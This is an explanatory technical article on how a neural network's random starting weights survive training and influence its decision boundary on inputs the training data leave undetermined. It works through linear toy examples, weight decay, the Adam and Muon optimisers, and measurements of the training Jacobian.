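# How random starting weights shape a neural network's decision boundary where the training data do not constrain it

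## Decision boundaries, random starting weights and inputs the data do not settle

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. The label depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step until the network's labels match the known labels of a set of examples. These examples cover only a small part of the inputs the network could receive. On the rest, the network's behaviour may depend partly on its random starting weights.

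The network consists of layers of units, and the number of units in a layer is its width. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted label changes, which happens where the two highest scores tie. With two labels, subtracting one score from the other gives a single function f(x), and the boundary is where f(x) = 0.

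A loss function turns the errors on the training examples into one number L, which is small when the scores strongly favour the right labels. Gradient descent lowers L by computing the derivative ∂L/∂w for each weight w and replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples. The training signal is this derivative, taken for a single weight or for a direction in the space of all weights. If changing w would not alter the loss on any example, the signal is zero and w keeps its value, unless training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step regardless of the training signal.

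### Why the starting weights are random

If all of a network's weights start at the same value, the units in each layer stay identical during training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a layer of two units. Both receive the same inputs and hold the same weights, so they produce the same output, get the same gradient and take the same step. However long training runs, the layer behaves as if it had one unit. Random batches do not help, since both units process the same batch. *SPARKLING* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that engineers enlarge by duplicating existing units, where the copies receive identical updates throughout training. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), perhaps the simplest remedy is random initialisation, which means drawing each weight independently from a probability distribution before training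 begins.

Random starting weights are the usual way to make a network's units differ from one another, though not the only one. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, started a deep image classifier with almost all its weights at zero and all its features identical, and it still reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks. Tiny irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors were enough to make the units differ. So the purpose of the random draw is to create differences between units, which does not require the particular starting values to survive training.

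The spread of the distribution does matter. A widely used recipe, known as He or Kaiming initialisation, comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They followed the variance of a unit's sum y from one layer to the next. For a unit with n inputs and independent weights of mean zero,

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E(x²),

where x is one of the incoming values. Each x is the output of a ReLU in the layer below. The ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so E(x²) is half the variance of the sum in that lower layer. Every layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w). If this factor is above 1, signals explode with depth, and if it is below 1, they die out. Setting it to exactly 1 gives

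Var(w) = 2/n,

which He and colleagues implement as a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(2/n), with all biases at zero. For a unit with 512 inputs the standard deviation is about 0.06. In their tests a 30-layer network trained successfully from this start, while an older recipe with variance 1/n left it completely stalled.

Each of these weights is small, but together they carry signals through an untrained network at full strength, so a weight that training never changes can still affect the output. The untrained network is also already a classifier with its own decision boundary. The function it computes, called its initial function, varies with the random draw of weights. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, scored 60,000 untrained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their average accuracy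 was 10%, the chance level, but some reached 14% and others only 6%. Initial functions can also strongly favor one class. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of dogs and cats through small untrained networks with ReLU units and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image). Most often a network assigned nearly all the photographs to one of the two classes.

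### What a seed fixes

Computers take their random numbers from a deterministic generator, and the seed is the number that sets the generator's starting point. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws. One seed commonly controls several parts of training. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the starting weights, the shuffling of the data before each pass, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training. Two networks that "differ only in their seed" may therefore differ in data order and dropout as well as starting weights. In the training pipeline behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), however, the seed set the starting weights and dropout, while the data came in the same order every time.

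To isolate the effect of the starting weights, an experimenter needs separate seeds for the weights and the data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) pairs every weight seed with every data-order seed and finds that the two produce similar amounts of variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to rely on that difference, but they show clearly enough that either source alone produces most of the spread. Even with every seed fixed, runs on several processors can differ slightly because of rounding.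 In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, rounding alone produced about a tenth of the spread in quality scores that new seeds produced.

### Three ways for data to leave a label open

An unconstrained region is a set of inputs on which networks that fit the training data equally well can still give different labels. Its formal counterpart in active learning, the study of how to choose which examples to label, is the disagreement region. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines this region using the version space V, the set of all classifiers in some family that label every training example correctly. The disagreement region contains every input x for which two classifiers h and h′ in V give different labels, so that h(x) ≠ h′(x). *Activized Learning* (2011) credits the standard algorithm built on this idea to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner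 in 1994.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions are equally correct. The predictors can behave very differently on data from a different source, and the random seed alone can determine which one the pipeline returns.

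Taken literally, the formal definition counts almost every input outside the training set as unconstrained, because a large enough network can fit its training examples and still give any other input any label. Yet independent training runs agree on most ordinary inputs. Jordan's fully trained networks averaged 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so pairs of these networks disagreed on at most about 11% of test images on average. The training procedure therefore determines many labels that the data alone do not. The starting weights could affect the label of an unconstrained input, but they do not necessarily do so.

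Suppose the input is a single number x, and the training examples are −2 and −1 with label A, and 1 and 2 with label B. A boundary anywhere between −1 and 1 fits all four examples, so the data don't determine the labels in that gap. Inputs that lie between training examples may not resemble them. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) splits standard datasets so that the test cases fall in a gap in the training data. On two of them, energy and naval, the cases in the gap behaved very differently from those around it.

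Training data can also leave gaps when the inputs are not numbers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested, like (()), and labeled "true", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing marks and was labeled "false". A network could classify all of these correctly by counting the marks or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for a string like ))((, which has equal numbers of each mark but is not properly nested, and the training set contained no such strings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the training kind. On 1,000 strings from the gap, 66 networks labeled every string "true", three labeled every string "false", and the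 others gave a mix of both labels. The networks differed partly because the researchers had deliberately varied the architecture and training settings. But with those held fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the data order often changed accuracy on the gap strings by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over ninety.

If the toy problem has a second input, z, that is zero in all four examples, the function f = x + c·z, with B for positive values and A for negative ones, fits the data for every value of c. At the point x = 1, z = 5, it gives B if c = 0 and A if c = −1. This ambiguity arises because the data do not vary in the z direction. The data subspace is the smallest linear subspace that contains all the training inputs, in this case the line z = 0, and no training example carries information about inputs off it. Real data also have directions in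 which they do not vary. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels, and *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) counts 65 pixels that are zero in all 70,000 images. These include the test images, so a normal accuracy test cannot reveal how a network would respond to ink in one of those pixels.

Inputs can also be far from all the data. In the earlier example with a single input x, the function f(x) = x classifies the four examples correctly. If we add a ReLU unit that computes max(0, x − 10) and has an outgoing weight of −2, the fit does not change, because the unit outputs zero on all four examples. Beyond x = 10, however, the network's output falls, and it crosses zero at x = 20. This creates a second boundary, past which the label is A again. A different outgoing weight would move that boundary or remove it. The three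 kinds of region can overlap. For example, an image with a very large value in a pixel that is otherwise always zero lies off the data subspace and also far from every example.

### The claim that chance alone draws the boundary

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, a computer security paper, Katzir and Elovici (2021) study whether a small change to an input that fools one network will also fool another. They treat this as a question of where each network's decision boundary lies, which they attribute to the algorithm, the training data and luck. The algorithm sets the boundary's general shape, which is flat for a linear method and highly complex for a deep network. The training data anchor the boundary at points with known labels, and luck determines its position where the data give no statistical support. Katzir and Elovici argue that as the data become sparser, the gradient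 signal for the region weakens and training is unlikely to update the random starting values, so the layout of the boundary there "will solely be determined by the initial random choice of the model parameters".

This bundles together three statements that one can test separately:

1. Where the data are sparse, the training signal is so weak that the relevant weights stay close to their starting values.

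2. The layout of the decision boundary in those places reflects these leftover values, and nothing else.

3. Networks that differ only in their starting weights therefore have different boundaries there.

One can check the statement about weights by comparing them before and after training. Its weakness is that sparse data in a region of input space need not mean a weak training signal for the weights that determine the output there, because the same weights can affect the output in other regions. The statement is most secure for a weight that connects an always-zero pixel to the first layer, since that weight does not affect the output on any training example. In the toy problem, however, the units that determine the output at x = 0 will usually be active at −1 and 1 as well, so the examples on either side of the gap can move their weights a long way.

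Katzir and Elovici's words "nothing else" are doubtful, at least for gaps in the training data. Of the 66 networks that followed the counting rule perfectly in Li and colleagues' experiment, 61 had a single layer and none had two. Every single-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting, whereas 18 of the 30 trained without it went by the first symbol of the string. Architecture and training settings therefore clearly affected how the networks treated inputs that the data left open. Katzir and Elovici could reply that their claim excludes these networks because their weights changed during training, but the claim would then cover fewer of the unconstrained inputs than their talk of sparse data suggests.

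The statement about seeds is usually tested by measuring churn, the share of inputs on which two training runs of the same recipe predict different labels. This statement could be true even if the other two were false. It is the only one of the three that Katzir and Elovici's own experiments address, because they compare finished networks trained from different starting weights. Jordan cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen (2021) that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to as much churn as an entirely new start. He reproduced it, although the result depended on how long he trained. Two such runs begin from practically the same weights, so leftover starting values cannot explain why their predictions differ.

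## Why gradient descent leaves some weights where they started

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds the products, so its output is f(x) = w·x. Suppose it has one training input x with target y, and the loss is L = ½(w·x − y)². The gradient is then

∂L/∂w = (w·x − y) x.

The bracket is a single number, the model's current error, so each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of x to the weights. With many training inputs, each step adds a sum of multiples of those inputs. Any weight vector can be split into a component inside the data subspace and an orthogonal component, which is at right angles to every training input. Gradient descent changes only the component inside the subspace, so the orthogonal component keeps its starting value however long training runs.

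Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that using random batches or momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, makes no difference here. Both methods only combine gradients with earlier weights, so they cannot move the weights in a direction missing from the training inputs.

Take the training input (2, 1) with target 1 and a step size of 0.1. From the starting weights (0.5, −0.5) the model outputs 0.5, which is 0.5 too low, and the first step adds 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0.1, 0.05). Each step halves the error, and the weights settle at (0.7, −0.4). A different start settles elsewhere:

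| | Start A | Start B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.3, 0.8) |
| Weights after training | (0.7, −0.4) | (0.02, 0.96) |
| Output on (2, 1), before and after | 0.5, then 1 | 0.2, then 1 |
| Output on (1, −2), before and after | 1.5, then 1.5 | −1.9, then −1.9 |

Both models fit the training example exactly. The input (1, −2) is orthogonal to that example, and training does not change either model's output on it. If the sign of the output decides the label, the two models give that input different labels.

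Most inputs combine a direction that training affects with one that it doesn't. For example, (3, −1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, −2), so model A outputs 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on it and model B outputs 1 − 1.9 = −0.9. Training set the first term of each sum to 1 and left the second at its starting value. Each model's decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. The two models give opposite labels in 66% of all directions from the origin, down from 86% before training.

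Gradient descent reaches the weight vector closest to its start among all those that fit the example. If it started at zero, it would reach (0.4, 0.2), the shortest solution, which gives an output of 0 on (1, −2). A linear model can start at zero, but a neural network normally cannot, because its units would stay identical.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which no learning occurs a frozen subspace. A linear model with N weights and P training examples, where P is smaller than N, has at least N − P frozen directions. In their formula for the error on new data, the variance of the starting weights in those directions remains however long the model trains, which is one reason they recommend small starting weights.

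### The first layer of a network

The argument carries over to a network because of the way the input enters the first layer. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and uᵢ is its outgoing weight. For one training example, the gradient with respect to wᵢ is a number times x if the unit is active, and zero if it is not. So wᵢ also moves only by multiples of training inputs. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, build their theorems on this fact. They train only the first layer, but the fact itself does not depend on that. Any layers above change the number that multiplies x, and x stays the same.

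For the 65 always-zero pixels in MNIST, the frozen component consists of the weights that connect them to the first layer, 33,280 in all if that layer has 512 units. Many training scripts subtract the average brightness from every pixel, which turns these zeros into a nonzero constant. Each unit's 65 weights then all receive the same gradient, so they change by the same amount and the differences between them stay exactly as they were at initialization. If the pixels are noisy or the images are shifted at random during training, the data subspace grows and fewer directions are frozen. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so none of its weights connects only to always-zero pixels.

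Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and look up a vector of weights for each token in a table called the embedding. A token that never occurs in the training text is like a pixel that is always zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, note that its row in the input table receives a gradient of exactly zero at every step. But if a model also uses this table to score the next token, as some do, the row receives a nonzero gradient because training lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next.

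Higher layers are less clear-cut because their inputs are the outputs of the layer below, which change as that layer trains. Each step still adds multiples of the current inputs to the weights, but over a whole run those inputs can cover many more directions than they do at any one moment. Advani and Saxe avoid this by holding a random hidden layer fixed, so when there are more hidden units than examples, the output weights stay frozen in the surplus directions throughout training.

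The output can also change when some weights stay frozen. In the linear example, the output on (1, −2) was the same before and after training because nothing else affected it. In a network, training changes the outgoing weights uᵢ and can change which units are active, so the same leftover component may have a different effect afterwards. The argument so far therefore supports only one of the three statements in Katzir and Elovici's claim, the one about weights, and only for some weights.

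### Directions that do not affect the outputs on the data

A more general version of the argument covers all layers at once. List every output that the network gives on every training example, and let J be the table of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. This table is called the Jacobian. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure of the Jacobian*, write the gradient of the squared loss as

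∇L = Jᵀr,

where r lists the errors. Now take a direction v in weight space that does not affect any of these outputs, so that Jv = 0. The training signal along v is v·∇L = (Jv)·r = 0, whatever the errors are. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output takes the place of r, and the conclusion is the same.

With 10,000 training images and ten classes, J, the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, has 100,000 rows. If the network has a million weights, at least 900,000 independent directions in weight space receive no gradient at any given step. The same count does not guarantee such directions in large language models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights and 23.8 trillion training tokens. Each token adds one row to J for every entry in the vocabulary, so J has far more rows than the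 model has weights. If any directions in that model receive no gradient, there must be a more specific cause, such as a token missing from the training text.

The Jacobian also changes during training. A direction in weight space that has no effect on the training outputs at the start may affect them later, and gradient descent then begins to change the weights along it. The weights keep exactly their starting component along a direction only if that direction has no effect on the training outputs at any point in training. The first-layer case is useful because the lack of effect there follows from the data and does not depend on the current weights.

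Changing a network's weights in some directions has no effect on its output for any input, so initial values that remain along those directions cannot shift the decision boundary. In transformers, for example, the query and key weight matrices are used to compute scores for how strongly one token draws on another. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) uses the fact that these scores depend on the two matrices only through their product. Rotating both matrices in matching ways therefore changes many weights without changing the network's function. So the number of weights that have not moved is a poor guide to how much of the initial function remains after training. The directions that matter for the boundary are those that affect the output on other inputs but not on the training data.

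### No signal and weak signal

Katzir and Elovici speak of a signal that weakens as data become sparse. A weak signal and an absent one can look alike when training stops, but they lead to different places if it continues. Consider a quadratic loss ½hθ² in a single direction θ, where h is the curvature. With very small steps, gradient descent follows dθ/dt = −hθ, and so

θ(t) = θ(0) · exp(−ht).

If h = 1, less than 1% of the starting value remains at t = 5. If h = 0.01, about 95% remains at t = 5, and it doesn't fall to the same level until t = 500. If h = 0, all of it remains forever. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) uses this quadratic case to introduce its measurements of how changes to a small network's starting weights affect its trained weights.

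Adding a second training input, (0.1, −0.2) with target 0, to the two-weight example shows the difference too. This input points in the direction that had no signal before, but it is short, so the curvature there is 0.05, compared with 5 along (2, 1). With the same step size of 0.1, each step leaves 99.5% of the orthogonal component. After 100 steps, the fit to (2, 1) is essentially perfect, but the outputs on (1, −2) are still 0.91 and −1.15. Stopping there because the loss is already tiny would leave the orthogonal component at 61% of its starting value. After 1,000 steps, the outputs on (1, −2) are about 0.01 and −0.01.

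Advani and Saxe work out when each situation arises for linear models with random inputs. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between input coordinates. With half as many examples as weights, half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero, so gradient descent either moves the weights along a direction at a reasonable speed or does not move them at all. With equally many examples and weights, it moves the weights along every direction, but arbitrarily slowly along some. With twice as many examples as weights, it moves them at a reasonable speed along even the slowest direction.

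Oymak and colleagues find a similar spread in typical deep networks, whose Jacobian has a few large singular values and many small ones. Each singular value measures how strongly the outputs respond when the weights move in a particular direction. Training quickly reduces the errors associated with large singular values and slowly reduces the rest. It normally stops long before the slower errors are gone, so some effect of the starting weights can remain even where more training on the same data would have removed it.

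### Units that never activate and losses that flatten

A ReLU unit whose sum is negative on every training example has zero output and zero slope on all of them, so the gradients for its incoming weights and its outgoing weight are zero. If the unit is in the first layer, its inputs are fixed, so under plain gradient descent it keeps outputting zero on the training data. Its output may still be positive away from the data, as it was for the unit max(0, x − 10) in the earlier toy problem.

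The recipe from He and colleagues would not directly produce a unit that is inactive on all the training data, because with zero biases and inputs on both sides of zero, every unit is active on at least one side. Such a unit has to come from a recipe with random biases, or from a training step that overshoots and pushes a working unit below zero on all the data. After an overshoot, the unit keeps the weights it had when it became inactive, which are no longer its starting weights.

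The loss can also leave weights near their starting values, because its gradient shrinks as the network fits the training data. For two labels, the standard choice is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the network's output, signed so that positive means correct. Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^q), which is 0.5 at q = 0, about 0.007 at q = 5 and about 0.00005 at q = 10. Melamed and colleagues conclude that, for any realistic number of steps, training effectively stops once every example has a moderately large q. The squared loss behaves similarly because its gradient is proportional to the error. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that, without weight decay, the gradient passed back to the hidden layer falls exponentially to zero if the last layer can fit the targets exactly. Hidden weights that have moved little by then will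 stay close to their starting values.

The two losses do differ in how much the starting weights still affect the labels. Training under the squared loss stops raising the output at 1, whereas training under the logistic loss keeps raising it, though ever more slowly. In the two-weight example, the logistic loss therefore keeps lengthening the component along (2, 1) and leaves the orthogonal component unchanged. At q = 10 the two models disagree in only 11% of directions, compared with 66% under the squared loss. Reaching q = 20 would cut this to about 5% but take roughly 22,000 times as many steps. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that when a linear model can separate the data, the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, or distance to the nearest example. That limit does not depend on the starting weights, but the output grows so slowly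 that the limit poorly describes a model trained for an ordinary length of time.

### What weight decay removes

Weight decay multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size, usually called the learning rate, and λ is the strength of the decay. A component without any training signal experiences nothing else, so after T steps the fraction that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ exp(−ηλT).

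With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, so about 5% of the component remains. These settings are realistic, since *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) uses the same learning rate and weight decay in its pretraining experiments. Those experiments run for 170,000 steps, which would leave under 1%.

In the two-weight example, when 5% of the orthogonal component remains, the two models output about 0.08 and −0.10 on (1, −2). The signs have not changed, so the labels still differ. On mixed inputs like (3, −1), the fitted part now dominates, and both models give a positive output. The models now disagree on 5 or 6% of directions, down from 66%. Weight decay can therefore make most labels agree without fully erasing the starting values, but it cannot determine the label of an input whose output depends only on those values.

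In *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020) prove that the starting weights have no effect on the final solution of linear regression if the squared size of the weights is penalised and training continues indefinitely. For plain gradient descent, this penalty is equivalent to weight decay. The penalised problem has a single solution, with no component orthogonal to the training data, and training converges to it from any starting weights.

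Liu and colleagues checked the decay formula on a released language model, OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training text is public. They found 251 tokens whose input vectors had shrunk almost to nothing, and none of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Of the 251 vectors, 250 had lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². These lengths correspond to an exponent of about −26.3, and the formula gives an exponent between −26 and −27 for the model's published training schedule. All tokens that did occur in the sample had vectors of length 0.11 to 0.60. The sample is a tiny part of the 5.13 trillion training tokens, so it does not rule out that the 251 tokens appeared elsewhere in training, but such a narrow range of lengths would be hard to explain if their vectors had received many gradients.

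How much of a starting weight survives therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, from 5% in the worked example to a few parts in a trillion in OLMoE. It also depends on which weights the recipe exempts from decay, and current practice varies. Liu and colleagues describe decay on all two-dimensional weight matrices, including the embedding, as standard. *Nothing from Something* (2026) follows that pattern in a model the size of GPT-2, exempting biases and the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports turning decay off for the embedding because very small token vectors led to large gradients in the early layers. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applies no decay to the embedding or the output layer.

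If a separate input table is exempt from weight decay, an unseen token's vector keeps its random starting value. Weight decay shortens the vector without changing its direction. Many language models then divide each vector by its size in a normalisation layer, which undoes moderate shrinkage. The divisor includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, so a vector stays close to zero only if it is small enough for this constant to dominate, as in OLMoE.

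### How Adam and other optimisers change the picture

Everything so far assumes that a step is a plain combination of gradients. This is not true of Adam, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) calls the dominant optimiser for large language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

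On the training input (2, 1), the gradient for the first weight is always twice the gradient for the second. Adam roughly evens this out, so its steps point along (1, 1) or the reverse, which is not a multiple of the training input. Qu and colleagues solve the one-example problem for sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam in which every weight moves by the same amount. From any start it adds

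r · sign(x) / (|x₁| + |x₂| + …),

where r is the initial shortfall in the output. Start A has r = 0.5 and ends at (0.67, −0.33), and start B has r = 0.8 and ends at (−0.03, 1.07). Both fit the example. Their outputs on (1, −2) are now 1.33 and −2.17, whereas gradient descent left them at 1.5 and −1.9.

The orthogonal component does move under Adam, but the effect of the starting weights remains. The gap between the two outputs has grown slightly, from 3.4 to 3.5. Adam adds a shift that depends on the error it had to correct, and nothing in the data pulls the orthogonal component towards any particular value. For linear regression in general, Shah and colleagues show that methods with a separate scale for each weight can leave the span of the data, and that the component outside it can then level off instead of returning to zero.

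However, Adam does not move a weight whose own gradient is always exactly zero, because dividing zero by anything still gives zero. This covers the weights for always-zero pixels and unseen tokens, and explains why the vectors in OLMoE, which was trained with a version of Adam, followed the pure decay formula so closely. A silent direction therefore stays frozen if it lies along a single weight, but Adam generally moves the weights along one that mixes several, like (1, −2).

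Adam also increases the difference in movement between weights with weak gradients and weights with none. It adds a small constant ε to the divisor, and any gradient well above ε that keeps the same sign produces nearly a full step. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves a weight at about 99% of full speed if ε is 10⁻⁸, but at only 9% if ε is 10⁻⁵. In OLMo 2, lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ led to larger updates early in training. A weight that plain gradient descent would hardly move during training can therefore move far under Adam, provided its gradient is not exactly zero.

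Even when all models start at zero, the choice of optimiser can change how they label inputs that the training data do not constrain. Wilson and colleagues constructed an artificial classification problem in which one feature of each input equals the correct label, two features always equal 1, and the others each appear in only one example. Adaptive methods (the family that includes Adam) give the label feature and the two constant features equal weight, so the constants outweigh the label feature and every new input gets the positive label. Gradient descent makes no errors on the same problem, as long as positive examples are not too rare.

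Singh tested nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights came closer to the true matrix than the five methods that treat each weight separately, including ordinary Adam. Smaller steps do not remove the difference. On four sets of satellite-type images with many colour bands, they brought Adam's solution closer to gradient descent's only up to a point, where the gap was still hundreds to thousands of times that between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. Whether an optimiser treats each weight separately does not fully predict which solution it reaches, since signum, one of the five methods that do, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size fell slowly enough.

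Singh's experiment on transformers used pairs of networks whose query and key weights differed by a matched rotation, so that both computed the same function before training. Under gradient descent, such a pair continues to compute the same function. Under Adam, the two diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. What the networks learned under Adam therefore depended on part of the random draw that has no effect on the untrained network's output and would have had none after gradient descent.

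Muon, a newer optimiser used for models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, is closer to gradient descent in this respect. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the strength of the update across directions instead of across individual weights. To do this, it multiplies the accumulated gradient matrix M on the left by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2). In the first layer, each row of M is a combination of training inputs, so each row of the product is too. Qu and colleagues confirm for a single example that an idealised Muon adds exactly what gradient descent adds, which would leave the outputs on (1, −2) at 1.5 and −1.9. In practice, engineers usually apply Muon only to the inner weight matrices and train embeddings and biases with Adam, so a single language model can contain both behaviours.

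These differences can also change the shape of a decision boundary. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam and gradient descent on small networks trained on clusters of points in the plane, and finds that gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one coordinate, while Adam learns a bent one that uses both. There is still no general theory for the networks discussed here. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses which margins Adam and Muon favour in networks with smooth units, and lists ReLU networks among its open questions.

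## How much of the starting weights survives in trained networks

The arguments so far show that gradient descent cannot move certain weights, but not what proportion of a real network's weights these make up. One way to estimate that proportion is to change the starting weights slightly, train again and measure how much of the change remains. Belrose and Scherlis did this for every direction in the weight space of a small network.

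### The training Jacobian

If the data, their order and the number of steps stay the same, training is a function F that takes the starting weights θ₀ and returns the final weights. For a small change δ to the start,

F(θ₀ + δ) ≈ F(θ₀) + Jδ,

where J now contains the derivative of every final weight with respect to every starting weight. Belrose and Scherlis call this table the training Jacobian. It differs from the Jacobian in the last section, which contained derivatives of the network's outputs.

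The singular values of J measure how training changes the length of a change in the starting weights. A network with N weights has N perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ, and a change of length 1 along one of them has length σ after training. Training erases the change if σ is 0 and amplifies it if σ is above 1. If σ is 1 and the change still points in the same direction, training has left it intact.

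In the two-weight example, σ is 0 along (2, 1), because gradient descent reaches the same value there from every start, and 1 along (1, −2). Starts A and B differ by (−0.8, 1.3), and the trained weights differ by (−0.68, 1.36), which is the part of the original difference that lies along (1, −2). For the quadratic loss, σ is exp(−ht), so it can be close to 1 either because there was no training signal or because the signal was too weak to have much effect during training.

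Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on small images of handwritten digits until the training loss was almost zero. Of the 4,810 singular values, one for each weight and bias, about 3,000 were extremely close to 1. A small change to the starting weights along the corresponding directions kept almost the same size and direction through training. Belrose and Scherlis call the space spanned by these directions "the bulk". About 500 singular values were larger than 1, some by orders of magnitude, and about 750 were clearly smaller. The counts do not add up to 4,810 because the three groups have no sharp borders.

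In research on the curvature of the loss, "bulk" instead means all directions except the few with the highest curvature. According to *BSFA* (2025), steps in this bulk produce most of the progress in training.

A singular value of 1 means that training preserves differences between sets of starting weights, which would also happen if it shifted every set by the same amount. Belrose and Scherlis therefore measured how far the weights moved and found little movement along the bulk compared with other directions.

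A derivative only describes very small changes, so they also retrained the network after changing the starting weights by lengths from 0.001 to 1,000. Along a randomly chosen bulk direction, the final weights changed by almost exactly the predicted amount at every size. The largest change was far longer than the network's whole vector of starting weights would be under the recipe from He and colleagues, which is about 12. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the prediction failed at a length somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The bulk result therefore holds for larger changes than the definition of a derivative suggests, although this test changed only one direction and a new seed changes all of them at once.

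### What the bulk does to predictions

To test whether the bulk matters, Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained weights a distance of 1 along each direction and measured how much the network's predicted probabilities changed. On test digits, the bulk directions had virtually no effect, while the others had a noticeable one. On images of white noise, the bulk directions had about as much effect as the others. On test digits with inverted colours, the effect of the bulk directions was no longer dramatically weaker than that of the rest.

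This is the best direct evidence that leftover starting weights affect a network's behaviour away from its training data. It covers only inputs that look nothing like the training images, so it is weak evidence about gaps between training examples. It also concerns probabilities, which can change a lot without changing the label.

Belrose and Scherlis argue that the bulk survives because it has almost no effect on outputs for data like the training set. To check this, they computed how an untrained network's outputs on the test digits change when its weights move in each direction. About 600 directions had almost no effect, and these overlapped strongly with the bulk. When they used white noise instead of the digits, only 65 directions had almost no effect, and these overlapped with the bulk no more than random directions would.

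The number 65 probably arises because adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the last layer's parameters can change in 65 independent directions that do this, one for each hidden unit and one for the bias. Moving along these directions doesn't change the predictions on any input, so any part of the starting weights that survives there is harmless.

The gap between 600 and 3,000 is more interesting, because most bulk directions do have some effect on the outputs for ordinary digits, at least before training. Their starting values may have survived because the signal was weak and the run ended after 25 passes through the data. If so, longer training would erase some of them.

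### Shared directions, different values

Two networks with different seeds have similar bulks. Belrose and Scherlis measured the angles between the two spaces and found far more overlap than between random spaces of the same size. Shuffling the training labels also left the bulk much the same, but training on white noise images produced hardly any singular values near 1. The bulk seems to depend mostly on the training images, which determine the combinations of weights that matter for the outputs.

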